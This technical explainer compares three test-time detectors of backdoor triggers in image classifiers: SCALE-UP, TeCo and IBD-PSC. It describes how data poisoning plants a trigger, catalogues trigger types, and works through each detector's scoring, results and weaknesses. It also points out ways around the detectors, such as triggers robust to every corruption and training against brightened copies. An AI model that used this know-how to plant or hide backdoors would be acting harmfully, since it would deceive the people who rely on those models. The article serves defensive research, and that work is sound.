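# Detecting Backdoor Triggers by Prediction Consistency: SCALE-UP, TeCo and IBD-PSC

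## What is a backdoor trigger, and what does a consistency test check?

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, the attacker tampers with the training data, the training run or the finished parameters before anyone uses the model. The model still classifies ordinary pictures correctly, but it outputs a class of the attacker's choosing, called the target class, whenever a picture carries a particular pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a small square in one corner, a faint image laid over the whole picture, or even a slight rotation. A picture that carries the trigger is a triggered input, and a picture without it is a clean input.

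Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the first demonstration in *BadNets*. They built a traffic-sign detector that misclassified stop signs as speed-limit signs when they had a sticker on them. When they photographed a real stop sign near their office with a yellow Post-it note on it, the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

A consistency test is a defence that runs while the model is in use. It records the model's prediction for an incoming picture, changes either the picture or the model slightly, and queries the model again. Predictions for triggered inputs tend to change differently from those for clean ones, and the test turns that difference into a score. One such detector, *SCALE-UP* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2023), brightens the picture. TeCo, described in *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li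 and colleagues, 2023), distorts it with noise, blur and similar effects. *IBD-PSC* (Hou, Feng and colleagues, 2024) enlarges some of the model's parameters instead.

Such tests are useful because the usual check on somebody else's model, its accuracy on held-out pictures, cannot reveal a backdoor, since those pictures don't contain the trigger. Gu and colleagues showed this on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using a single bright pixel in the bottom-right corner as the trigger. They ran the attack for all 90 pairs of digits, each time training the model to classify one digit as another when the pixel was lit. On clean digits, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a model without the backdoor. On triggered digits, the model failed to give the attacker's answer at most 0.09% of the time.

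One network can hold both behaviours. Gu and colleagues suggest picturing two networks side by side, one that classifies and one that looks for the trigger, with a last layer that switches between them. The attacker usually cannot add a second network, because the user fixes the architecture, but training can encode both jobs in the weights of one. They found filters in the first layer of the digit model that responded specifically to the trigger, and three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the traffic-sign model that fired only when the sticker was there.

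### Planting a trigger through the training data

The usual way in is data poisoning. The attacker takes some clean training images, puts the trigger on each, changes their labels to the target class and mixes them back in. Guo and colleagues write the first of these steps as

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m\odot t$$

where $x$ is the original image, $t$ the trigger pattern, and $m$ a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel ($\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel). For a solid patch in the corner, $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere. For a faint overlay, $m$ has the same small value everywhere.

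Training on the mixed data then minimises a loss with two parts:

$$\min_\theta \; \sum_{i=1}^{N_b} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\, y_i\big) \;+\; \sum_{j=1}^{N_p} L\big(f(x'_j;\theta),\, y_t\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model with parameters $\theta$, and $L$ is the ordinary classification loss, which is small when the model gives high probability to the stated label. The first sum runs over the $N_b$ clean images with their true labels $y_i$, and the second over the $N_p$ triggered images with the target class $y_t$. A model that always answered $y_t$ would make the second sum small but the first large, and a model that ignored the trigger would do the reverse. The total is lowest for a model that classifies images by their content unless the trigger is present, in which case it answers $y_t$. The victim's ordinary training already tries to reduce this total, because it adds up the loss over all examples,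 including the poisoned ones.

Hou and colleagues give an example on CIFAR-10, a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 training images of 32 by 32 pixels. At a poisoning rate of 10%, 5,000 of these images carry a 3-by-3 black-and-white grid in the lower-right corner and the label of class 0, while the other 45,000 are unchanged. The grid covers 9 of 1,024 pixels. The pictures underneath it come from many classes, so the grid is the one feature that reliably goes with the label, and learning it is the easiest way to reduce the second sum. Liu and colleagues similarly hypothesize that the model learns a shortcut. The resulting ResNet-18 classified 92.9% of clean test images correctly and had an attack success rate of 100%, so it assigned every triggered test image to class 0.

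A backdoor attack can succeed with a poisoning rate far below 10%. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) added 115 poisoned images to a face-recognition set of about 600,000, a rate of roughly 0.02%, and the trained model identified more than 80% of triggered faces as the target person. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the set covered 1,283 people with about 470 images each on average, so the 115 poisoned images were still a substantial share of those labeled as the target. Even so, the 5 to 10% used in the main experiments on the three detectors is high.

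### The attacks and their triggers

Early defences often assumed that the trigger was a small patch, identical on every image. Attackers responded with triggers that spread over the whole image or differ between images, so a trigger's coverage and whether it varies between images both matter when judging a detector. The table follows the descriptions by Guo, Liu, Hou and their colleagues.

| Attack | Trigger | Local or global | Fixed or image-specific |
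|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | Small patch of pixels, typically in a corner | Local | Fixed |
| Label-consistent (LC) | Patch on training images that already belong to the target class, so that all labels stay true | Local | Fixed |
| PhysicalBA | Patch whose place and look at test time may differ from training | Local | Fixed pattern, variable placement |
| Blend | A picture (Hello Kitty, for instance) or random noise, mixed into the image | Global | Fixed |
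| TUAP | A perturbation that pushes any picture towards the target class; labels stay true | Global | Fixed |
| Low-frequency (LF) | Pattern that aims to escape detectors searching the image's frequency spectrum for artefacts | Global | Fixed |
| BATT | Rotation or shift of the whole picture; 16 degrees of rotation in the IBD-PSC experiments | Global | Fixed |
| WaNet | Slight elastic warping | Global | Sources differ |
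| ISSBA (also SSBA) | Invisible pattern that a neural network hides in each image | Global | Image-specific |
| Input-aware (IAD) | Pattern that depends on the image | Spread out | Image-specific |
| LIRA | Invisible pattern that depends on the image | Spread out | Image-specific |

Hou and colleagues use WaNet as their example of an image-specific attack, whereas Liu and colleagues list it as invisible but not image-specific. Both classifications can be defended, because the same warp changes different pixels in different images. The meaning of a claim that a detector "handles image-specific triggers" therefore depends on which attacks it was tested against.

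With Blend, the attacker can also vary the pattern's strength. Chen and colleagues mixed it in weakly when poisoning the training set, to hide it from people, and more strongly at test time, because the attack success rate rose with the pattern's share of the mix.

Some attacks differ in more than how the trigger looks. SRA, the subnet replacement attack, uses no poisoned data. The attacker instead overwrites the parameters of a narrow strand of neurons inside a clean, trained model. The two-part loss therefore does not describe how the backdoor got in, and any explanation of a detector that relies on that loss needs a reason why it should also apply to SRA. TaCT is source-specific, so its trigger works only on pictures of certain classes. For example, a patch might make the model classify trucks as aeroplanes but have no effect on cats. Adap-Patch is a data-poisoning attack designed to evade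 the defences of its time.

### What the defender has to work with

In all three papers, the defender has a model from a third party and did not control its training. Inputs arrive one at a time, and the defender must decide whether each contains a trigger before acting on the model's prediction. The SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC papers both compare the detector to a firewall. It blocks triggered inputs but does not remove the backdoor from the model.

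Other defences filter the training set, change the training procedure, examine the whole model for signs of a backdoor, or try to repair it. Hou and colleagues point out that these generally require training or fine-tuning, which many users of a downloaded model lack the resources for. Someone who only rents access to a model cannot use these defences at all.

The detectors need different levels of access to the model. SCALE-UP and TeCo need only hard-label access, where the defender submits an image and gets back only the predicted class. This suits a commercial service that runs the model on its own machines. IBD-PSC needs white-box access, which means the defender has the model file and can read and change its parameters. STRIP, an older detector, needs an intermediate level of access, the predicted probabilities. It overlays clean images on the suspicious one and measures how random the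 predictions become. The later papers use STRIP as a point of comparison.

The detectors also differ in whether the defender needs clean pictures. TeCo needs none. SCALE-UP has one version that needs none and another that uses a few from each class (100 per class in the main experiments). IBD-PSC used 100 in total. These are modest requirements for a standard classification task, but the defender needs a trustworthy source of clean pictures.

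### The template that all the detectors share

Let $C$ be the suspicious model and $x$ the incoming picture. Every consistency test then runs through the same steps:

1. Record the original prediction, $C(x)$.
2. Make several altered versions, either of the picture or of the model.
3. Query again with each altered version and record the predictions.
4. Compute one number from how the predictions reacted.
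5. Flag the picture as triggered if that number exceeds a threshold.

In the fourth step, SCALE-UP computes the share of brightened copies that keep the original label, and IBD-PSC computes the average confidence in the original label across the altered models. TeCo records how strong each kind of distortion must be before the label changes, then computes how much those strengths vary. A high score in SCALE-UP or IBD-PSC therefore means that the prediction is stable, while a high score in TeCo means that it withstands some kinds of distortion much better than others.

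The defender does not need to know what the trigger looks like, which class is the target, or whether the original prediction was right, which the defender usually could not check. But the tests respond to the trigger and the backdoor together, so they cannot recognise a trigger pattern in a model without a backdoor. When Guo et al. and Hou et al. ran the same comparison on such models, confidence fell in much the same way for pictures with and without the trigger pattern.

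### How to read the scores

Suppose a detector scores nine pictures, with higher scores meaning more suspicious. The four triggered pictures get 0.95, 0.90, 0.80 and 0.40. The five clean ones get 0.85, 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random triggered input scores above a random clean one. Calculating it requires no threshold. The four triggered pictures score above 5, 5, 4 and 3 of the five clean ones, which makes 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 17/20 = 0.85. A value of 1 means perfect separation, 0.5 is chance, and a value well below 0.5 means the score ranks the two groups the wrong way round.

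The other two measures need one. With a threshold of 0.7 the detector flags three triggered pictures and one clean one. The false positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags, here 1/5 = 20%. Precision is the share of flagged inputs that really are triggered, 3/4, and recall is the share of triggered inputs that it flags, also 3/4. F1 combines them:

$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = 0.75$$

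F1 depends heavily on the threshold. If the detector flags only scores above 0.9, it catches one of the four triggered pictures and F1 drops to 0.40. If it flags every score above 0.35, it catches all four but also flags two clean pictures, a false positive rate of 40%. F1 is then 0.80, the highest possible here. This matters when comparing papers, because Liu and colleagues report the best F1 over all thresholds, while Hou and colleagues fix the threshold of IBD-PSC at 0.9 for every attack and dataset. To find the best threshold, a defender would need labelled examples of the attack, which defenders do not have.

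The false positive rate also matters more in use than in a test set, where triggered pictures are common. For example, if ten of 10,000 pictures carry a trigger, a detector that catches all ten and flags 2% of the clean ones raises about 200 false alarms.

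## How does SCALE-UP test an input by brightening it?

In 2021, Yiming Li and others reported that raising a trigger's pixel values does not weaken a backdoor attack and can even strengthen it. The SCALE-UP paper, which Li later co-wrote, builds on this finding. A defender does not know where the trigger is and so cannot brighten it alone. Guo and colleagues therefore tried multiplying every pixel in the picture by the same number.

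SCALE-UP reports an experiment with ResNet-34, a common type of image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10 under two attacks: BadNets, with a 4-by-4 square of random pixel values as the trigger, and ISSBA. Enough training images were poisoned to bring the attack success rate to at least 99%. The experiment multiplied the pixels of clean and triggered test pictures by larger and larger factors, and recorded at each factor the probability that the model still gave to the label it had chosen for the original picture. In the backdoored models, this confidence fell for clean pictures and stayed roughly level for triggered ones. In a model without a backdoor, it fell for both. The paper calls this effect scaled prediction consistency.

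### Counting the copies that keep their label

The experiment used the model's probabilities, which a defender with hard-label access does not see. Guo and colleagues therefore replaced the average confidence with a count. The defender makes several brightened copies of the picture, and the score, SPC, is the share of copies that get the same label as the original:

$$\mathrm{SPC}(x) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{n \in S} \mathbb{I}\{C(n \cdot x) = C(x)\}$$

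Here $C(x)$ is the class the model predicts for picture $x$, $S$ is the set of multipliers, for example {3, 5, 7, 9, 11}, and $|S|$ is the number of multipliers. $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the labels match and 0 otherwise. The defender picks a threshold $T$ and flags the picture if $\mathrm{SPC}(x) > T$.

Suppose a backdoored CIFAR-10 model has "truck" as its target class. The defender submits a clean picture of a ship and a picture of a frog that carries the trigger, and the model returns these (invented) labels:

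| Copy | Clean ship | Triggered frog |
|---|---|---|
| Original | ship | truck |
| 3 times | ship | truck |
| 5 times | ship | truck |
| 7 times | aeroplane | truck |
| 9 times | aeroplane | truck |
| 11 times | aeroplane | bird |
| SPC | 2/5 = 0.4 | 4/5 = 0.8 |

With $T = 0.5$ the defender flags the frog and accepts the ship. The count loses some of the information in the probabilities. If the model's confidence in "ship" drops from 0.99 to 0.40 and no other class gets more than 0.40, the copy still counts as fully consistent.

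The count is also coarse, because with five copies SPC can take only six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1). When a reviewer at ICLR, the conference that published the paper, worried about false alarms, Guo and colleagues answered in their *Rebuttal* that users can adjust $T$ to trade recall against precision, but the six values leave few settings to choose from. The strictest useful setting flags only the pictures that score 1. Setting $T$ to 1 flags nothing, because no score can exceed it.

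AUROC can hide this. Suppose every triggered picture scores 1, as do 15% of the clean ones, and the other clean pictures score less. AUROC counts a tie as half a win, so it is 0.85 + 0.15/2 = 0.925, which looks strong. But a defender who can accept a false positive rate of at most 10% has no usable threshold, because even the strictest one that catches any triggered pictures flags 15% of the clean ones.

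Two later papers ran into this problem. *InstantForget* (2026) compared several detectors on image classifiers, setting each threshold on clean pictures for a 10% false positive rate, and found that SCALE-UP's discrete score left it with an unusable threshold. *IDEA* (2026) tested an adapted SCALE-UP on software agents that operate a computer through its graphical interface, setting the threshold on 1,000 clean steps per model for a 1% false positive rate. The threshold equaled the maximum score every time, so the detector never flagged a step, clean or triggered.

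### What brightening does to the pixels

Image files usually store each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. Multiplying can push a number past 255, and SCALE-UP then sets it back to 255. Any number above 255 divided by the multiplier therefore ends up at the maximum:

| Multiplier | Values that become 255 |
|---|---|
| 3 | above 85 |
| 5 | above 51 |
| 7 | above about 36 |
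| 9 | above about 28 |
| 11 | above about 23 |

When an image's pixel values are multiplied by 11, a pixel turns white if all three of its original color values are above about 23, which is 9% of full brightness. In most photographs this leaves little except the deepest shadows, so the copy looks more like a silhouette than a brighter photograph.

Brightening can change a pixel's colour, because its red, green and blue values reach the maximum at different multipliers. The conference slides by Guo and colleagues include the colour (0.3, 0.2, 0.1), a dark brown on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Multiplying by 3 gives (0.9, 0.6, 0.3), an orange with the same proportions. Multiplying by 5 would give (1.5, 1.0, 0.5), but clipping reduces this to (1, 1, 0.5), a light yellow. At 11 times, the colour is white. The slides offer the intuition that a network responds to a trigger more linearly than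 to ordinary features, roughly as $f(x) = ax + b$. However, clipping interrupts this linear growth, because the pixel's values stop increasing past a certain multiplier.

Brightening does not change pixels at 0 or 255, and Hou and colleagues point out two errors that result. If a clean picture is mostly black and white pixels, its brightened copies are nearly identical to the original, so the predicted label stays the same and the detector raises a false alarm. If the area around a trigger is bright, brightening turns large parts of the picture white and can hide a trigger such as a white square. The prediction then changes, and the detector misses the picture. *TED++* (2025), which presents a newer detector, lists the same limit.

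The type of error depends on both the trigger and its background. A black square stays black under any multiplier and stands out more as its surroundings turn white. A white square disappears against a pale sky but stays visible on a nearly black background.

Guo and colleagues report that SCALE-UP may fail on simple tasks such as MNIST and GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs. They suspect that models overfit the clean pictures in these sets too, which makes clean predictions as stable as triggered ones. Clipping could also explain a failure on MNIST, whose digits are already almost entirely black and white, but not on GTSRB, whose photographs are in colour.

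The trigger in the opening experiment has 16 pixels, with 48 random colour values. If those values are spread evenly between 0 and 255, multiplying them by 11 leaves only four or five below the maximum, and the square becomes almost white. SCALE-UP still separated BadNets pictures from clean ones very well on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 0.971. So brightening cannot work only by strengthening the trigger, at least at the higher multipliers. Guo and colleagues' theorem does not resolve this, because its proof multiplies the pixels without clipping them at 255.

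SCALE-UP also depends on how the model prepares its input. Image classifiers commonly subtract a fixed mean and divide by a fixed standard deviation, both computed once over the whole dataset, so a brightened image reaches the network as a different input. *STEP* (2026) identifies this as a condition for SCALE-UP to work. Its experiments applied SCALE-UP to a speaker-recognition model under seven backdoor attacks, scaling the loudness of recordings instead of brightness. The AUROC was between 49.99% and 50.05% for every attack. These near-chance results would fit a model that evens out the loudness of each recording before processing it, because every scaled copy would then keep its label.

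### Correcting for differences between classes

Guo and colleagues found that the SPC of clean pictures in backdoored models varied considerably from class to class, so a single threshold produces more false alarms in classes whose predictions change less under brightening. Their second version of SCALE-UP, called data-limited (the first is data-free), uses clean pictures from each class to correct for this.

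For each class $i$ the defender computes the SPC of the clean pictures $X_i$ and takes the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$:

$$\mu_i = \mathbb{E}_{x \in X_i}[\mathrm{SPC}(x)], \qquad \sigma_i = \sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{x \in X_i}\left[(\mathrm{SPC}(x) - \mu_i)^2\right]}$$

The paper prints $x$ where the second formula here has $\mathrm{SPC}(x)$. This must be a slip, since it would subtract an average score from a picture. When a new picture arrives, the defender looks up the mean and standard deviation for its predicted class $\hat{y}$ and corrects the score. The formula for this step, as printed, is

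$$\mathrm{NSPC}(x) = \mathrm{SPC}(x) - \frac{\mu_{\hat y}}{\sigma_{\hat y}}$$

The usual way to standardise a score is $(\mathrm{SPC}(x) - \mu_{\hat y})/\sigma_{\hat y}$, which measures how many standard deviations it lies above the class average. The printed formula can rank pictures in the opposite order. Suppose clean ships have a mean SPC of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while clean birds have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Two pictures, one predicted as a ship and one as a bird, both have an SPC of 1. Their standardised scores are 8 for the ship and 1 for the bird, so the ship looks more suspicious. The printed formula gives 1 − 2 = −1 for the ship and 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 for the bird, so the bird looks more suspicious.

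It is hard to tell which formula produced the results. Guo and colleagues say they were inspired by batch normalisation, a standard network component that subtracts the mean and then divides by the standard deviation, which suggests that the fraction in the formula is misplaced. But they add that they "automatically balance two terms" of the formula to bring them to the same level, which makes sense only if SPC and $\mu/\sigma$ are separate terms. They do not explain how the balancing works. The README of their code covers how to extract and save SPC scores, but not the class correction or the balancing. Anyone who reimplements this version has to choose a formula and decide what to do when all the clean pictures of a class have the same SPC, because $\sigma$ is then 0.

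The model labels every triggered picture as the target class, so the correction compares it with clean pictures of that class. If those clean pictures also keep their labels when brightened, the correction lowers the scores of triggered pictures too.

The defender also needs many clean pictures. At 100 per class, CIFAR-10 requires 1,000 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, requires 20,000. Guo and colleagues found that detection on Tiny ImageNet improved with more pictures and reached its best level at about 100 per class.

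### What the original experiments found

Guo and colleagues tested both versions against six attacks on ResNet models and compared them with STRIP, ShrinkPad, DeepSweep and Frequency. ShrinkPad shrinks the picture and pads it back to its original size. DeepSweep applies a series of image transformations. Guo and colleagues left out its fine-tuning stage, which a defender with hard-label access could not run. Frequency uses a second neural network to look for traces of a trigger in the picture's frequency spectrum. Each table cell gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, then on Tiny ImageNet.

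| Detector | BadNets | LC | PhysicalBA | TUAP | WaNet | ISSBA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIP | 0.989 / 0.959 | 0.941 / 0.939 | 0.971 / 0.959 | 0.671 / 0.638 | 0.475 / 0.501 | 0.498 / 0.471 | 0.758 / 0.745 |
| ShrinkPad | 0.951 / 0.871 | 0.957 / 0.938 | 0.631 / 0.672 | 0.869 / 0.866 | 0.531 / 0.498 | 0.513 / 0.492 | 0.742 / 0.737 |
| DeepSweep | 0.967 / 0.951 | 0.921 / 0.930 | 0.946 / 0.939 | 0.743 / 0.759 | 0.506 / 0.503 | 0.729 / 0.714 | 0.802 / 0.799 |
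| Frequency | 0.891 / 0.864 | 0.889 / 0.859 | 0.881 / 0.864 | 0.851 / 0.837 | 0.461 / 0.428 | 0.497 / 0.540 | 0.745 / 0.732 |
| SCALE-UP, no clean pictures | 0.971 / 0.936 | 0.947 / 0.904 | 0.969 / 0.939 | 0.816 / 0.763 | 0.918 / 0.943 | 0.945 / 0.948 | 0.928 / 0.905 |
| SCALE-UP, with clean pictures | 0.971 / 0.947 | 0.954 / 0.911 | 0.970 / 0.939 | 0.830 / 0.763 | 0.925 / 0.946 | 0.945 / 0.949 | 0.933 / 0.909 |

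SCALE-UP's lead in the averages comes mostly from WaNet and ISSBA, where the other detectors are close to chance, apart from DeepSweep on ISSBA. On the other four attacks, the lead shrinks on CIFAR-10, where SCALE-UP without clean pictures averages 0.926 and DeepSweep 0.894. It disappears on Tiny ImageNet, where DeepSweep averages 0.895, slightly ahead of SCALE-UP's 0.886 without clean pictures and 0.890 with them. STRIP is better on BadNets on both datasets, and ShrinkPad is clearly better on TUAP, the attack SCALE-UP detects least well.

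A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair because the other detectors were all designed for patch triggers. The *Rebuttal* notes that all of them detect TUAP to some extent, even though its trigger covers the whole picture. It attributes their failures on WaNet and ISSBA to triggers that vary from picture to picture. The table supports this explanation for the two datasets tested. The results therefore show less about how SCALE-UP compares with detectors designed for varying triggers.

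Another reviewer pointed out that the paper had used only ResNet, so Guo and colleagues added tests on Tiny ImageNet with VGG-19, an older network with a different architecture. The average AUROC was 0.868 without clean pictures and 0.887 with them, still higher than the other four detectors, the best of which reached 0.788. Results for single attacks differed a lot from those on ResNet. Without clean pictures, the AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.767 for ISSBA and rose from 0.763 to 0.858 for TUAP. The class correction helped more on VGG-19 than on ResNet, raising the AUROC for ISSBA to 0.836.

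Several smaller experiments varied the attack:

- With larger patches for BadNets and PhysicalBA on Tiny ImageNet, the AUROC stayed above 0.93.
- When every class of CIFAR-10 served as a target class for some trigger, the AUROC was still at least 0.883.
- Against a source-specific attack, SCALE-UP reached 0.971 on CIFAR-10, while STRIP, which expects the trigger to work on any picture, fell to 0.617.
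- With a BadNets poisoning rate of only 0.4% on CIFAR-10, the trigger worked on fewer than 70% of the pictures that carried it. The AUROC was above 0.95 for the triggered pictures that did reach the target class, and above 0.8 for all triggered pictures.

The first number in the last experiment matters more to a defender, since a trigger that fails to change the prediction does no harm. Even so, Guo and colleagues warn that detection may get much worse when the attack success rate is low, because the test relies on the model overfitting the triggered pictures. They also found that the test was far weaker when they replaced the brightening with random noise, and that an attacker can defeat it by training against brightened copies, though this has a drawback for the attacker.

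The number of brightened copies used for the main results is less clear. The paper gives {3, 5, 7, 9, 11} only as an example. An appendix reports that detection on Tiny ImageNet improved as $n$ grew and in most cases was at its best from $n = 11$. However, the appendix describes $n$ as the number of coefficients, while the formula uses it as the multiplier. If the appendix means the multiplier, clipping may explain why detection stopped improving, because multiplying by 11 already turns most of a photograph white. In either case, the copies add little time because the defender sends them to the model as a single batch. Guo and colleagues measured a slowdown of about 5%.

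### How the set-up affects the numbers

For the main evaluation, Guo and colleagues added a copy of each test picture, clean and triggered, with slight random noise (magnitude 0.05), so half of the pictures were noisy. They did this to keep the detectors from overfitting the standard test sets, and they write that the noise had no significant effect on accuracy or attack success rate. The noise could still change the predicted labels of some brightened copies, so these AUROC values are not directly comparable with those of papers that use the unaltered test sets.

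Earlier work had found that dense attacks such as ISSBA and WaNet make a CIFAR-10 model unusually sensitive to noisy or unfamiliar pictures, which could reveal the backdoor to a defender with clean samples. For the version of SCALE-UP that uses clean pictures, and for the ablation study, Guo and colleagues added a small share of poisoned samples (at most 5%) that affected labels other than the target class, so that the model would respond to noisy pictures as a clean model does. It is reasonable to assume that a careful attacker would do this. But if the two versions of SCALE-UP ran on different models, the small gains from the class correction (0.005 on CIFAR-10 and 0.004 on Tiny ImageNet) might come from the models instead. However, some pairs of scores, such as those for BadNets and ISSBA on CIFAR-10, are identical to three decimals, which would be unlikely if the models differed.

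SCALE-UP trained all its models except those for PhysicalBA without data augmentation, the random flips and crops that most training uses to reduce overfitting. The aim was to show the properties of each attack more clearly. Leaving out augmentation probably also helped the detector, which relies on the model overfitting to the trigger.

The Tiny ImageNet classifiers were also weak. The backdoored models classified as few as 37% of clean pictures correctly, and the models without a backdoor as few as 40%. Brightening probably changes the predictions of such inaccurate classifiers easily, which would give clean pictures low SPC scores and make them easier to tell apart from triggered ones. A more accurate model would change its predictions on clean pictures less often, and Guo and colleagues suggest this as the explanation for the failures on MNIST and GTSRB.

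## What does TeCo measure when it corrupts an image?

SCALE-UP only brightens an image, while TeCo distorts it in fifteen ways and flags it if the predicted label stays the same under some distortions but changes at low severity under others. If the label never changes, the image gets a score of 0, the lowest possible.

The name TeCo, short for test-time corruption robustness consistency evaluation, is easy to misread. "Consistency" here means that the label changes at a similar severity under different kinds of distortion. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) correctly describes triggered inputs as the ones with inconsistent label changes. *STEP* instead presents TeCo as a detector of suspiciously stable predictions, which is SCALE-UP's idea.

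### The finding in backdoored models

Hendrycks and Dietterich created the distortions for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) to measure how well image classifiers handle poor-quality images. The 15 types each have five levels of severity, so one image yields 75 distorted versions.

| Group | Corruption types |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise, shot noise, impulse noise |
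| Blur | Defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur |
| Nature | Snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic transform, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Liu and colleagues applied all 75 combinations of corruption type and severity to test pictures for models backdoored by five different attacks. For each combination, they measured accuracy on clean pictures and the attack success rate on triggered ones. As severity rose, accuracy on clean pictures fell in a similar way for most corruption types, but the attack success rate differed much more between types. Under the input-aware attack, for example, the trigger withstood some corruptions very well and failed quickly under others. Earlier researchers had noticed that some image transformations disable a trigger while others do not, but they built their defences on a single transformation.

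These curves are averages over a whole test set, and they support the claim about triggered pictures better than the claim about clean ones. If more triggered pictures keep their label under fog than under noise, some of them must keep it under fog and lose it under noise, so those pictures respond unevenly. For clean pictures, matching curves don't show that each picture responds evenly. If half of them failed only under noise and the other half only under blur, the two accuracy curves would coincide even though every picture responded unevenly. Only a test on single pictures can show whether a clean picture fails at similar severities across corruption types.

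### From curves to a score for one picture

A defender has one picture and no true label for it, so TeCo replaces accuracy with changes in the predicted label:

1. Record the label of the undistorted picture.
2. Take one corruption type and apply it at severity 1, then 2, and so on up to 5.
3. Stop at the first severity that changes the label and write that number down. If the label never changes, write down 6.
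4. Repeat for the other corruption types, which gives fifteen numbers.
5. Compute the standard deviation of those numbers, and flag the picture if it exceeds a threshold $\gamma$.

With $s_k$ for the number recorded under corruption type $k$, $K$ for the number of types and $\bar s$ for the mean of the recorded numbers, the score is

$$\mathrm{TeCo}(x) = \sqrt{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}(s_k - \bar s)^2}$$

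Take two pictures, a clean ship and a frog that carries a trigger, and only five corruption types (the severities are invented):

| First severity that changes the label | Clean ship | Triggered frog |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 3 | 6 |
| Fog | 3 | 6 |
| Gaussian noise | 4 | 1 |
| Pixelation | 3 | 6 |
| JPEG compression | 3 | 1 |
| Mean | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Standard deviation (TeCo score) | 0.4 | about 2.4 |

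With a threshold of 1, the defender flags the frog and accepts the ship. The decision doesn't depend on the mean. The frog's score would have been 0 whether its trigger had failed at severity 1 under all five corruptions or at severity 3 under all five.

TeCo stops at the first change in prediction, so a label that flips at severity 2 and returns at severity 3 is recorded as 2. It needs up to 75 extra queries per image with the full set of corruptions.

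### The blind spot for sturdy triggers

The algorithm implies that TeCo cannot detect a trigger that survives every corruption at every severity, though Liu and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. All fifteen numbers are 6, so their standard deviation is 0 and the image passes as clean. By SCALE-UP's logic, an input this stable would be suspicious.

How robust a trigger must be to escape TeCo depends on the threshold. With fifteen corruption types and a threshold of 1, a triggered image whose prediction holds under fourteen types and changes under the last at severity 1 scores about 1.25, and the defender catches it. If the prediction changes under the last type only at severity 3, the image scores about 0.75 and escapes. So a trigger can escape without being perfectly robust, but it has to come close.

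The clearest sign that this happens in practice comes from audio. *STEP* tested TeCo on the same speaker-recognition model as SCALE-UP, using five types of sound corruption at five severities. On six of the seven attacks, the AUROC was between 4.8% and 21.0%, so TeCo usually ranked clean recordings as more suspicious than triggered ones. *STEP* explains this by saying that the corruptions disrupted clean speech more than they disrupted the triggers.

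That explanation also implies that the experiment must have scored the spread of predictions, as the real TeCo does, although its description of TeCo suggests it scored their stability. A stability score would have ranked the sturdier triggers above clean speech and pushed the AUROC above 50%. Reversing the score would not have fixed the detector. It would have raised the AUROC from 4.8% to 95.2% on the attack that uses a room's echo as its trigger but lowered it from 85.4% to 14.6% on the ultrasonic attack, and a defender does not know beforehand which kind of trigger to expect.

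Liu and colleagues came close to testing the blind spot on images when they let the attacker use the corruptions as data augmentation during training, which might make the trigger robust to all of them. On GTSRB with a small transformer, the AUROC for BadNets, Blended and SSBA fell only slightly, from between 0.91 and 0.94 to about 0.90. This is reassuring, but it covers only one dataset and one architecture. They also designed an attack directly against the score, which weakened detection but made the attack somewhat less effective.

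### What the original experiments found

Liu and colleagues tested seven attacks at a poisoning rate of 10%: BadNets, Blend, LF, input-aware, WaNet, LIRA and SSBA. They used five datasets, which were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar pictures in 100 classes), GTSRB, Tiny ImageNet and ImageNet200 (larger photographs in 200 classes). They also used four architectures, two of them convolutional networks (PreActResNet18 and WideResNet101-2) and two of them transformers (MobileViT-xs and Swin-Base), which use attention to relate patches of the picture to one another.

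The comparison included STRIP, which had 100 clean images to overlay, and Frequency, which had all the clean training images to learn from (50,000 for CIFAR-10). The table gives the average AUROC across the attacks, along with TeCo's worst single result.

| Dataset | Model | STRIP | Frequency | TeCo | TeCo's weakest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PreActResNet18 | 0.584 | 0.888 | 0.918 | SSBA, 0.868 |
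| CIFAR-10 | MobileViT-xs | 0.554 | 0.882 | 0.876 | BadNets, 0.682 |
| GTSRB | PreActResNet18 | 0.690 | 0.784 | 0.940 | BadNets, 0.869 |
| GTSRB | MobileViT-xs | 0.667 | 0.826 | 0.940 | Input-aware, 0.847 |
| CIFAR-100 | PreActResNet18 | 0.656 | 0.865 | 0.920 | LF, 0.834 |
| CIFAR-100 | MobileViT-xs | 0.702 | 0.873 | 0.944 | WaNet, 0.898 |
| Tiny ImageNet | PreActResNet18 | 0.741 | 0.891 | 0.969 | WaNet, 0.888 |
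| Tiny ImageNet | MobileViT-xs | 0.717 | 0.858 | 0.974 | LIRA, 0.938 |
| ImageNet200 | WideResNet101-2 | 0.724 | 0.830 | 0.966 | SSBA, 0.922 |
| ImageNet200 | Swin-Base | 0.885 | 0.825 | 0.985 | BadNets and Blend, 0.978 |

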